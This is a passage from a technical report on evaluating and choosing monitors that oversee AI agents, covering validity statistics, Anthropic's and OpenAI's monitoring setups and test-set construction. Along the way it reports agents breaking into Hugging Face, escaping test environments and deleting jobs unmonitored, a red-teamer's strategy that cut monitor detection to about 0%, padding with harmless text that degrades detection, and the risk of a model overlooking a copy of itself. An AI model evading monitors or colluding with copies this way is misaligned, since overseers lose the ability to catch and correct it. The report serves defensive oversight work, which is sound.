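The average correlations in the table are 0.22, 0.67 and 0.11, so G is 0.11, C is 0.11 and M is 0.56. More than half of the variance is method variance. A monitor that is good at classifying illogical steps would probably also be good at classifying missing steps, but the result would be weak evidence of whether it could locate either kind of step. The next table compares this pattern with two others.

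| Average correlation | Method variance | One general ability | Two separate abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same construct, different method | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Different construct, same method | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Both different | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

If all four tests measured one general ability, the same few monitors would do well on all of them, and a laboratory could use any of the tests to choose between monitors. If the tests measured two separate abilities, the best monitor could depend on the kind of error but would depend much less on whether the laboratory asked for classification or localization.

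Campbell and Fiske point out that whether something is a construct or a method depends on the tester's purpose. A laboratory that wants to roll agents back needs a monitor that can locate errors, so localization is a construct for that laboratory. The first table would then show two well-separated abilities, classification and localization, each of which carries over from one kind of error to the other.

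High correlations across all traits and methods are also ambiguous. Campbell and Fiske discuss tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, each with verbal and pictorial questions. By one estimate, 61% of the systematic variance was common to all four tests, 21.5% came from the form of the questions and 11.5% from their subject. The common variance could reflect practical experience, or it could reflect the multiple-choice format and the motivation to do well on tests. Campbell and Fiske call it uninterpretable without additional, more varied methods and traits. Four tests of monitors that all use synthetic transcripts from one model would have the same problem.

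Model size is another possible cause. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that when researchers analyze benchmark scores with the factor models used for human abilities, the dominant factor appears to stand in for model size. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so a study that mixes small and large models will tend to find one general ability. That finding is little help to a laboratory choosing among three frontier models. On HINTBench, the detection and localization rankings agreed much less closely among the ten strongest models than among all 13.

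C2-Faith comes close to the design in the example, but it had only three judges and measured missing steps with a completeness score rather than by localization. Even with 40 monitors, a correlation near 0.2 would have a standard error of about 0.15, which is small enough to distinguish 0.67 from 0.22 but not 0.22 from 0.11.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the method's first three requirements to language models that play users with set personalities. In 360 comparisons, 99% met the first requirement, that different methods agree, but only 71% met the third, and 68% met all three. A study that checked only the first would have found almost nothing wrong. Results were weakest for imagination, where 18% met the third. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a similar matrix for language models, in which the methods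 are direct questions, paraphrases, other languages and personas.

### How many framings a test needs

Generalizability theory splits measurement error into parts with different causes, such as the raters, the questions and the occasion. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) contrasts it with classical test theory, which has a single error term. The size of each part shows whether a test needs more raters, more questions or more occasions.

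If every judge assesses every item under every framing, the generalizability coefficient for a ranking of judges is

coefficient = Vj / (Vj + Vjf/nf + Vji/ni + Vres/(nf·ni)).

- Vj is the variance between judges in their average performance over all the framings and items of interest.
- Vjf is the variance of the interaction between judge and framing.
- Vji is the variance of the interaction between judge and item, which arises because some judges do better on particular transcripts.
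- Vres is the remaining variance, including run-to-run noise.
- nf and ni are the numbers of framings and items in the test.

The general difficulty of a framing or item cancels out, as it did in the additive model. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the expected correlation between two such tests with different framings and items.

Suppose Vj is 16, Vjf is 9, Vji is 100 and Vres is 900, in squared percentage points. Judges then typically differ from the average by 4 points overall, and gain or lose another 3 points under a particular framing. The last column gives the smallest gap between two judges that would be significant at the 5% level, which is 1.96 times the square root of twice the error variance.

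| Framings | Items | Coefficient | Significant gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 0.59 | 9.3 |
| 1 | 4,500 | 0.63 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 450 | 0.84 | 4.8 |

Using ten times as many items hardly raises the coefficient, because Vjf/nf doesn't depend on the number of items. With one framing, the coefficient can never exceed 16/(16 + 9), or 0.64. Using four framings raises it far more and requires only 1,800 verdicts per judge, compared with 4,500 for the larger single-framing test.

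*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured such a ceiling in the other type of ranking, where judges rank chatbots. Nine judges scored 42 systems, making about 350,000 judgements in total. The ceiling comes from the interaction between system and judge. With a single judge, no number of MT-Bench questions could raise the coefficient above 0.60, or above 0.80 when Anand counted only the six current judges. When the judges chose the better of two answers, the ceiling was 0.99. They disagreed much more about how many points an answer deserved than about which answer was better. In the comparisons, however, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

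Anand also found that caching can hide run-to-run noise. At first, 99.8% of the repeated requests returned a stored copy of the earlier answer, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent.

The interaction with framing is sometimes small. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared a basic prompt with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that supplied extra material, and reports that the prompt and its interaction with the model accounted for little variance relative to other sources. But a ranking depends on the differences between judges, and variance that is small compared with the differences between items can still be large compared with the differences between judges.

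If a laboratory will use only one framing in deployment, it should test in that framing. A judge's gain or loss there is then part of what the laboratory wants to know, so the interaction counts as signal:

coefficient = (Vj + Vjf) / (Vj + Vjf + (Vji + Vres)/ni).

With the same variances and 450 items, this is 25/27.2, or 0.92. Under this model, scores from the deployment framing would correlate at 0.96 with the judges' true performance in deployment. Scores from one other framing would correlate at 0.61, and averages over four other framings at 0.73. Testing several framings is therefore better for a published claim about which model is best, but not for a laboratory that has already settled on a prompt and answer format.

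### Reliability figures that describe the test

The coefficient also depends on which judges take part. If a laboratory tests only strong candidates and Vj falls from 16 to 4, the coefficient for one framing and 450 items drops from 0.59 to 0.26 because the judges' scores are closer together. The test is as precise as before, since the significant gap is still 9.3 points.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows a more serious form of this problem in reliability statistics that need no correct labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 assessed short science answers against checklists of ten points. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. One of the statistics was the Kuder–Richardson coefficient,

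KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p)/s²),

where K is the number of points on the checklist, p is the share of answers that meet a given point, and s² is the variance of the answers' total scores. It measures how consistently the points on the checklist rank the answers.

KR-20 was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, so if it were taken as the judge's reliability, a perfect judge would also have scored 0.52. The two values are this close partly by luck, because Haiku's errors tended to occur together, which raised the coefficient. But the formula has no term for the judge, so it cannot separate the judge's errors from the make-up of the test. In simulations with Haiku's error rate of 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

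The other two statistics, the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, look like the accuracy of a pass-or-fail decision. For the error-free verdicts, the dependability index was between 0.54 and 0.68, and Livingston–Lewis accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.85. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten points as a sample from a longer checklist, so it counts the choice of points as a source of error even when the judge makes no errors.

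*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) takes low reliability as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge, a rule Zhu criticizes. The paper varies the prompt, but its reliability figure still rises with the variety of the samples. A monitor would likewise look more reliable on a mix of flawless and disastrous transcripts than on borderline ones.

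Zhu recommends calculating each statistic for the correct labels as well, and reporting the judge's errors directly. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present, and a laboratory can act on those figures. A laboratory without labels can still measure how far verdicts depend on wording by giving the judge the same answers under several phrasings, but three phrasings are too few. In simulations of a judge that was perfectly consistent under each phrasing, the estimated coefficient ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 in the middle 90% of studies. Zhu did not run this experiment on a real judge.

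### Responding to the right changes

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct test of validity. A valid judge should change its verdict when an edit alters the construct and keep it otherwise. In the disk-cleaning example, a monitor should still raise an alarm if the agent lists the folders in a different order, but not if the user's request is edited to tell the agent to switch off the log.

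Chen and colleagues measure two probabilities. Invariance, S, is the chance that the verdict stays the same after an edit that preserves the construct. Sensitivity, R, is the chance that it changes after an edit that alters the construct. They prove three things about the pair:

- Every combination of S and R is possible, so a high S guarantees nothing about R.
- Each can be perfect in a useless judge. One that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1.
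- A judge can have the higher R at its usual threshold and still be worse at every matched level of S.

The third result is the reason to compare monitors' detection rates at the same false-alarm rate. S + R − 1, the counterpart of net discrimination, is 0 for both of the useless judges and 1 for a perfect one, so Chen and colleagues go too far when they argue that no single number can distinguish a valid judge from a broken one. However, S + R − 1 doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes.

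In one experiment, seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. Some edits to the claims widened their scope, for example from one river basin to all basins, and others made them stronger, for example by deleting "may". Three people independently decided whether each edit made the claim go further than the evidence, and the test included only the edits that at least two of them read as intended.

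With thresholds set so that S was at least 0.90, the judges nearly always ignored changes that did not matter (average S was 0.945) but missed about two-thirds of those that did (average R was 0.319). R ranged from 0.09 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.56 for Claude Haiku 4.5, even though Haiku was the least consistent when regrading the same text. All seven judges detected wider scope more often than greater strength, with averages of 0.38 and 0.26.

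The exact figures depend on the set-up. A judge may detect a change but not move its grade far enough to cross the threshold, which lowers R. The judges were also only loosely matched on S, which ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. Chen and colleagues had to drop two kinds of edit that were meant to be harmless, both of which added length, because the annotators could not agree that they were. None of the edits involved misbehaviour by an agent, so a laboratory should reuse the method but not rely on these figures.

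Zhang and Beheshti's paired medical notes exposed low sensitivity in a similar way, but common benchmarks can fail to reveal it because surface features predict many of their labels. A program using only features such as length, punctuation and formatting picked the human-preferred answer in 67.4% of MT-Bench pairs. On RewardBench, choosing the shorter response was right 59.7% of the time. A judge could therefore beat chance on either benchmark without assessing quality. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the MT-Bench result reflects a fault in the test or a real preference for longer answers.

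### Tests of people and tests of models

Psychologists developed most of these tools for people. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as a "postulated attribute of people", and users of personality tests usually assume that a person will be much the same next month. A monitor may have no such stable trait. A new prompt moved Qwen3-14B from last to first of four on AutoMonitor-Bench, and a provider can replace a model without changing its name. If the ability to notice misbehaviour depends on the prompt, there may be no construct for a test to measure.

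Construct validity theory requires less stability than this objection assumes. Cronbach and Meehl say that the theory of the construct determines whether stable scores support an interpretation. Messick also applies validity to scores for objects and institutions, such as a school's dropout rate. A school can change when its staff or rules change, much as a monitor changes with its prompt. The construct can belong to the model and prompt together. Generalizability theory also measures instability rather than assuming there is none. If judges' abilities were entirely specific to each framing, Vj and the coefficient would both be zero.

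The objection is stronger against correlations across models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) treats each model like a person in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. But models from the same company share training data and methods, and Apollo Research found that they also share errors, so 25 models may amount to far fewer independent cases. Kearns's finding about model size adds to the problem. Error rates under the deployment prompt and tests with paired edits avoid this problem because they describe one monitor at a time. A laboratory with a handful of candidates should rely on those before interpreting a table of correlations.

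## Does a monitor need to be tested in the conditions where it will run?

Measuring a monitor's error rates under the deployment prompt takes more work than reading a published ranking. A laboratory has to collect transcripts like its own, label them and run every candidate on them. The argument that this work is necessary has four premises:

1. Some rankings change with the task framing for reasons other than noise and thresholds.
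2. Laboratories run monitors in framings that differ from those in benchmarks.
3. Choosing a monitor in the wrong framing can cost a lot of performance.
4. Choosing the model that is strongest in general does not avoid that cost.

The evidence for the first two is good. The other two hold mainly for labs that cannot run the strongest models on all their transcripts.

### Do rankings really change?

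A few genuine cases are enough to support the first premise, and there are at least two. Qwen3-14B improved under AutoMonitor-Bench's evidence prompt, and two of Xu's seven models collapsed on long sessions.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives results for two monitors that the company ran on its own agents. Both used Claude Opus 4.6. The first answered immediately, and Anthropic later replaced it with a version that reasoned before answering. The table shows the percentage of bad transcripts that each version flagged. MonitorBench Hard is a set of 20 difficult transcripts, and each version judged them three times.

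| Test | No reasoning | Reasoning | No reasoning, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic dangerous or scheming transcripts | 92 | 100 | 97 |
| SHADE-Arena, agent without extended thinking | 89 | 94 | 95 |
| Minimal-LinuxBench (69 transcripts) | 70 | 93 | 83 |
| MonitorBench Hard | 90 | 87 | 96 |
| The same, 200,000 harmless tokens before | 68 | 63 | 81 |
| The same, 200,000 before and 200,000 after | 5 | 32 | 11 |

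The version that reasoned also flagged more real internal traffic, 1% compared with 0.3% for the version without reasoning. The last column adjusts for this by using the binormal model with equal spread to estimate what the version without reasoning would have detected if it had also flagged 1%. The estimates are rough, partly because Anthropic measured the two versions' traffic at different times.

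After the adjustment, reasoning no longer helps on SHADE-Arena, but it still helps by about 10 points on Minimal-LinuxBench. On MonitorBench Hard, the version without reasoning leads until harmless text follows the bad action, and then it falls far behind. With only 20 transcripts, its leads could easily be due to chance. Its unadjusted 27-point deficit in the last row is about 2.3 standard errors, even if the three runs on each transcript are counted as one. The results therefore suggest a reversal but do not establish one. A ranking of models could not have helped Anthropic choose between these monitors, because both used the same model.

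### How laboratories run their monitors

A benchmark usually gives a monitor one transcript and scores its answer, but Anthropic's system in April 2026 was more complicated. One monitor read the agent's output, including its reasoning, but not the prompt. It covered all output from the most common agent software when the agent used extended thinking. A second monitor read the prompt and the output. It received everything the first monitor flagged, a 25% sample of the calls in which agents on the common software took actions, and 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use.

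Sampling affects some actions more than others. A later prompt normally contains the earlier conversation, so the second monitor can still catch an action it did not see at the time. If each call has an independent chance q of entering the sample, the monitor reads an action followed by m more calls with probability

1 − (1 − q)^(m + 1).

If each call has a 25% chance (q) of being sampled for review, an agent's last action has a 25% chance of reaching the monitor, and an action with five calls after it has an 82% chance. If q is 0.2%, an action with a hundred calls after it has an 18% chance. A benchmark that shows the monitor every transcript does not measure how often sampling causes it to miss an action.

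A flag from either monitor then had to pass a second stage before anyone saw it. This stage discarded 95% of the flags from the monitor that read prompts. People reviewed about 50 transcripts a week. Anthropic tested the second stage by mixing into a day's traffic five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise in which staff imitated a misbehaving agent. Four of the five reached the researchers. In real use, the monitor flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because it concentrated on more dangerous behaviour.

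GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks reach human review. The criticism is slightly too strong, because Anthropic did test this with five transcripts. But the result, four out of five, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 99%, so it is weak evidence of what the whole system would catch.

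OpenAI's monitor covered more of the traffic. At the time OpenAI described it, the monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking, which received the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, the system processed tens of millions of internal coding transcripts in five months. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level.

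OpenAI also said that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. The absence of top-level alerts could mean either that nothing severe happened or that the monitor missed something severe.

Deployment conditions also change quickly. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), lists Opus 4.8 as the monitor that reads prompts, so the April results are for a monitor that Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment before the command runs. That classifier must decide before seeing what the agent does next, whereas in most benchmarks the monitor reads a finished transcript.

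Anthropic's tests are closer to deployment conditions than most benchmarks, since they include up to 400,000 tokens of harmless text and some transcripts of real misbehaviour. But its April account of monitoring does not give the monitors' prompts, the usual length of a transcript or any comparison with other models. It also reports no full test of the system against attackers trying to evade it.

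Outside review has filled few of these gaps. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight and based solely on the report. An outsider therefore doesn't know the conditions well enough to say which published benchmark, if any, matches them.

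### What the wrong choice costs

When the same judges have published scores on two tests, we can roughly estimate selection regret. In each row below, the laboratory chooses a judge by its score on the first test and then uses it for the second.

| Test, then use | Candidates | Chosen | Best in use | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2-Faith: detection rate on marked steps, then naming the exact step | 3 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini | 12.2 points |
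| MT-Bench, then JudgeBench | 21 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.034 kappa |
| MT-Bench, then JudgeBench | 2 | Llama 3.3 70B | Kimi K2.5 | 0.437 kappa |
| MT-Bench, then RewardBench | 21 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 |
| HINTBench: detection, then localization | 13 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 |
| Contact-centre data: classification, then judging | 22 | Qwen-3.8-27B | Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.08 agreement |
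| AutoMonitor-Bench: yes-or-no prompt, then evidence prompt | 4 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen3-14B | 0.09 net discrimination |
| Long-RewardBench: 4,000 tokens, then 128,000 | 4 | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 44.3 points |

Most of the losses are small, and some are probably smaller than they look, because the "best in use" judge is the one with the highest measured score and may rank first partly by chance. The loss of 0.034 on JudgeBench, for example, is less than one standard error.

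The three large losses have different explanations. On C2-Faith, a laboratory that chose by net discrimination instead of the detection rate would have picked o4-mini and lost nothing. On Long-RewardBench, many of Llama's answers to long inputs were probably unreadable or missing. A trial on a few dozen long transcripts would have revealed this, but that trial would itself be a small test in deployment conditions.

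Llama and Kimi scored almost the same on MT-Bench, at 0.465 and 0.461, but on JudgeBench Kimi scored 0.720 and Llama 0.283. The MT-Bench gap is far smaller than the standard error of about 0.015, so a careful laboratory would have called it a tie. If it had then chosen by tossing a coin, its expected JudgeBench score would have been 0.22 lower than Kimi's. A larger version of MT-Bench might have separated the two, but it could still have put Llama first. Only a test of correctness would have revealed Kimi's advantage. This pair is an extreme example, and most pairs that tie on MT-Bench are closer on JudgeBench.

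The number of extra cases a weaker monitor misses depends on how much misbehaviour there is. If one in 10,000 transcripts is bad, ten million transcripts contain 1,000 bad ones, and a monitor with a detection rate ten percentage points lower misses 100 more of them. Whether that justifies a test depends on what the agents did in those 100 transcripts.

Some recent failures came from gaps in what was monitored, not from the choice of monitor. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's monitors missed this because they did not run on those evaluations, even though OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of traffic was outside its coverage. METR had also found that Anthropic's monitoring missed calls to subagents, which an agent starts to handle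 parts of a task. ai.rud.is describes an incident in which an unmonitored subagent deleted a large number of jobs, and Anthropic learned of it from the damage.

A better monitor would not have helped in any of these cases. Suppose a monitor runs on only half of the bad transcripts and detects 80% of those, so it catches 40% of the total. Replacing it with one that detects 90% raises the share caught to 45%, while running the old monitor on everything raises it to 80%. A laboratory with large gaps in coverage should usually close them before it puts much effort into comparing models.

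Different monitors can also share a weakness. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found a strategy that reduced detection to about 0% for both versions of the Opus monitor. Choosing between the two versions would not have helped against an agent that knew this strategy.

### Is it enough to choose the strongest model?

If one general ability accounts for most of the differences between monitors, a laboratory could skip the comparison and use the most capable model available. The table of losses gives this view considerable support. Of 21 candidates, the winner on MT-Bench lost almost nothing on two benchmarks that test something different. GPT-5.6 also was first or tied for first at every length up to 32,000 tokens in Subramanian's test, and the strongest judges on *PRIMEAPE* were the least affected by a change of prompt. Apollo Research found that Claude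 Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 did well on all five kinds of failure it tested.

Storf and colleagues provide the best evidence from monitors themselves. With basic prompts, the partial AUROC of GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro varied by less than 0.02 on average. They then used two sets of synthetic transcripts to choose combinations of model and prompt, and tested the chosen monitors on 7,500 transcripts of agents working in real software environments. They selected a monitor based on Gemini using one synthetic set and a monitor based on Sonnet using the other. These scored 0.866 and 0.853 on the realistic transcripts, so choosing with the less suitable set lowered the score by only 0.013.

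They also tried choosing and refining a monitor on 1,000 realistic transcripts of the same kind as those in the final test. It scored 0.81, no better than the monitors they had chosen on synthetic data. This is direct evidence against having to test in deployment conditions, although the refinement was brief and the transcripts covered only some of the environments in the final test.

Research on image classifiers supports the same view. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared classifiers' accuracy on familiar data with their accuracy on unfamiliar data, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. The two were strongly correlated across model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training, so a classifier that did better on familiar images usually did better on unfamiliar ones too.

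A simple model shows how correlation limits selection regret. Suppose that n monitors' scores in the test and in deployment both follow bell curves and correlate at r. On average, the best of n monitors is m standard deviations above the mean, where m is 1.54 for ten monitors and 1.89 for 21. The winner of the test will be about r × m standard deviations above the mean in deployment, so

expected loss = (1 − r) × m × σ,

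where σ is the standard deviation of the monitors' scores in deployment. With ten monitors, a correlation of 0.9 and a standard deviation of five points, the expected loss is only 0.8 points. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 3.8 points.

The loss can be even smaller when the same models lead on every task. The rankings on MT-Bench and JudgeBench correlate at only about 0.5, and the range of scores on JudgeBench suggests a standard deviation of about 0.16 in kappa. From these figures, the formula predicts a loss of about 0.15, but the actual loss from choosing the MT-Bench winner was 0.034. Most of the reordering was further down the ranking, which does not affect a laboratory that can use the winner.

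#### Cost and speed

Many laboratories cannot run the top-ranked monitor on every transcript. Apollo Research paid $0.42 per transcript for Opus 4.8 with high reasoning, $0.19 for Sonnet 5 without it and $0.04 for Gemini 3 Flash with high reasoning. At those prices, ten million transcripts would cost $4.2 million, $1.9 million and $400,000 respectively. A company running its own models would pay less than these list prices, but the strongest model would still take computing power from other work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that developers often run cheap monitors widely and save stronger ones for riskier activity.

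Storf and colleagues considered Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as monitors but dropped both because they cost too much. Their finding that three models were about equal therefore applies only to models they could afford, and it does not show that the strongest model is a safe choice.

Speed matters when a monitor has to approve an action before the agent takes it. Opus 4.7, the fastest of the strong judges in Apollo Research's test, typically took about 20 seconds to assess a transcript. At that rate, checking each of the 405 steps in the longer disk-cleaning example would add more than two hours. A shorter answer from the monitor would take less time, but a laboratory might still need a smaller model.

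Rankings are less dependable among these cheaper models. Llama and Kimi tied on one benchmark but scored far apart on another, and weaker judges were more sensitive to the prompt on *PRIMEAPE*. Apollo Research also found that smaller models were less consistent when they scored the same transcript again. Laboratories that use a cheap monitor for most of their traffic therefore have the most to gain from testing it on that traffic.

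#### Equal on average

Monitors with similar average scores can have different weaknesses. Apollo Research found that Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to excuse actions that nobody had explicitly forbidden, such as bypassing a request for human confirmation before a destructive change to a database. If a laboratory's agents often work on databases, that weakness could matter more than a small difference in average score.

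The results on image classifiers also have exceptions, since Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial distortions of images and for a dataset of tissue samples. Their theory, based on a simplified model of the data, is that changes in the relationships between features can weaken the correlation. Nobody can tell from a benchmark alone whether the correlation will be strong or weak for a new kind of transcript. Storf and colleagues found similar scores, but only under a limited range of conditions. The synthetic transcripts they used to choose monitors had median lengths of about 4,500 and 21,800 tokens, so they could not use them to find out which monitor fails after several hundred thousand.

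Laboratories also have a reason to avoid using their most capable model as a monitor, even when they can afford it. That model may be the one that needs monitoring, and a misaligned model might overlook misbehaviour by a copy of itself. Anthropic ran a few small tests of this and saw no concerning behaviour, but noted that the scenarios were probably not very realistic. In its own monitoring system, Anthropic used the older Opus 4.6 to monitor the more capable Mythos Preview.

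#### Knowing how much a monitor misses

If one model were best under every framing, the laboratory would not need a test to choose a monitor, but it would still need one to find out how much the monitor misses. Anthropic's version with reasoning caught every synthetic dangerous transcript but only 32% of the difficult ones with harmless text before and after them. Anthropic considers that arrangement less like its own system, which checks a transcript repeatedly as it grows.

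The answer format can matter as much as the transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a partial AUROC of 0.27 when Storf and colleagues asked it for a yes or no, and 0.905 when they asked for a score from 1 to 10. Partial AUROC penalizes yes-or-no answers because they give only one point on the ROC curve, but the gap is still far larger than any they found between models. A laboratory that knew only that it had the best model could not tell whether its monitor would catch nearly everything or miss most of what matters, so it could not decide how much freedom to give its agents.

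## How to choose and validate a monitor for a deployment

Published rankings can supply a shortlist of candidates. To find out which candidate works best on its own agents, and how much that candidate misses, a laboratory can follow seven steps:

1. State the decision that the monitor serves.
2. Record the deployment conditions.
3. Build test cases from real transcripts, some with an inserted failure and some clean.
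4. Tune each candidate's prompt with equal effort.
5. Set every candidate to the same false-alarm rate.
6. Compare the candidates on the same transcripts, in the deployment framing and in a few plausible variants.
7. Choose by a rule fixed in advance.

### The decision and the conditions

The decision comes first because it determines how much harm a false alarm does. If an alarm adds a transcript to a review queue, a false one wastes a few minutes of staff time. If an alarm stops the agent, a false one can waste hours of the agent's work. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a study of robots by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues in which interruptions caused large losses. With a false-alarm rate above 2% to 3%, even a monitor that caught every failure instantly would lose more through needless resets than it saved. A real monitor with a false-alarm rate of 7.25% did worse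 than never intervening.

The record of deployment conditions should cover the prompt, the answer format, the model version and its reasoning setting, the usual and maximum transcript lengths, how often the monitor runs, and how many alarms people can review. It should also list the agent's tools, which are easy to overlook. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors for agents that had obeyed instructions planted in text they read. Most of these detectors were small statistical models trained on records of tool calls.

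When all the tools were known, a detector that used the sequence of calls had an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.830 for one that used only features such as the number of calls. Hiding every tool name reversed their order, as the first fell to 0.674 and the second stayed at 0.830. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt that asks a language model whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. Its AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.765 when the tool names were hidden. A laboratory that often gives its agents new tools should therefore include new tools when it tests monitors.

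### Building the test cases

A laboratory rarely has enough real misbehaviour for a test, so it has to insert some. If it edits its own transcripts, they keep their usual length, tools and clutter, and it knows which ones it made bad. Apollo Research built its severity test this way. Each bad transcript should have a matched clean version, so that a monitor can't score well by flagging risky kinds of task. The clean version needs a harmless edit made by the same method, because otherwise a monitor could score well by detecting the editing. In the disk-cleaning example, the agent could check the size of its command log in the clean version and switch the log off in the bad one.

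The laboratory then has to check that each insertion worked. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) used 120 sets of synthetic audit documents, 20 clean and 100 with one inserted error each. Independent checks confirmed that every error was in the intended place and that the clean sets contained no errors.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, set a stricter standard. They accept inserted failures as evidence only if the failures pass five tests:

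1. The failure matches a documented kind of failure.
2. No simple check for traces of the insertion finds it.
3. The altered and clean runs otherwise look alike.
4. The label does not depend on any detector.
5. People confirm that it is a real fault.

Zhao and colleagues did not use either of their own two sets of inserted faults as evidence about which methods work best. In the first set, each insertion broke a regular pattern in the links between steps, and a check for that pattern found the faults perfectly. The second set did not have this trace, but the results of the first three tests were inconclusive and people had not yet confirmed the faults.

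Such clues can also occur without any insertion. In one of their six sources of agent configurations, the permission a task needed always came first in the list. A rule based only on this order found all 510 unnecessary permissions with no false alarms. On AgentDojo, another benchmark, Abbasi and colleagues found that searching for five fixed phrases from the attacks gave an AUROC of 0.998. A laboratory should try a few crude rules on its test set, based on length, position or common words. If one of them does well, the laboratory should fix the test set before using it to rank monitors.

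Inserted failures may still differ from natural ones. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports 30 agent runs with no inserted failures, 11 of which failed. The monitors caught one of the three cases in which an agent invented a count, and they ranked the failures no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language-model monitors because the sample is tiny, the monitors were statistical models, and the agents ran with more randomness than usual. It is still a good reason to save every real failure and report results on them separately, even if there are only a dozen.

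Inserted failures also omit any steps that a deliberately misbehaving agent might take to prepare or hide its actions. Transcripts from staff who imitate such an agent, as in Anthropic's red-teaming exercise, can supply some of these steps.

#### Labels made by models

Insertion reduces the need for models to label transcripts, but a model often makes the edit, checks it or assigns its severity. If a candidate monitor uses the same model, the test partly measures the model's agreement with itself. In the permissions test by Zhao and colleagues, many labels counted a permission as unnecessary only if two models agreed that it was. As the judge, either model would have caught every permission labeled unnecessary this way, so the judge had to be a third model. Zhao and colleagues add that even models from different companies can agree because they share preferences.

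The laboratory should therefore keep the candidates' models out of the labelling and have people check the cases on which the candidates disagree, since those decide the ranking. If two monitors disagree on 9% of 280 bad transcripts, people need to read only about 25 to check the comparison. They should also read a random sample of the rest, because a wrong label there would distort both monitors' detection rates.

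### Tuning with equal effort

Storf and colleagues raised one model's score by 0.19 by choosing a better prompt, so a well-tuned weak model could beat an untuned strong one. Every candidate should get the same number of trial prompts, the same tuning transcripts and the same cost limit. The final prompts may differ, since each monitor would run with its own prompt in deployment. A shared prompt would favour the model it was written for.

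The tuning transcripts must be separate from the test transcripts. Suppose 15 prompts each have a true detection rate of 90%, and any two of them disagree on 9% of 280 bad transcripts. The highest-scoring prompt would appear about two percentage points better than it is, by luck. Mikhailov and colleagues chose the main prompts for *PRIMEAPE* using the same comparisons they used to score the judges, and note that separate data would have avoided this problem. Different versions of one transcript should also be in the same set.

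### Setting the false-alarm rate

Comparing the candidates at one false-alarm rate prevents a stricter monitor from looking like a more capable one. It also tests them in the region that matters, since ROC curves can cross. The right rate depends on how common misbehaviour is. If a share π of transcripts is bad, and the monitor has detection rate D and false-alarm rate F, then

share of alarms that are real = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

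Suppose one transcript in 1,000 is bad, D is 90% and F is 1%. Among 100,000 transcripts, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 good ones. About 8% of its 1,089 alarms are real, so reviewers read about 12 transcripts for each bad one they find. If F fell to 0.1% and D fell to 50%, about a third of the alarms would be real, but the laboratory would miss half of the bad transcripts.

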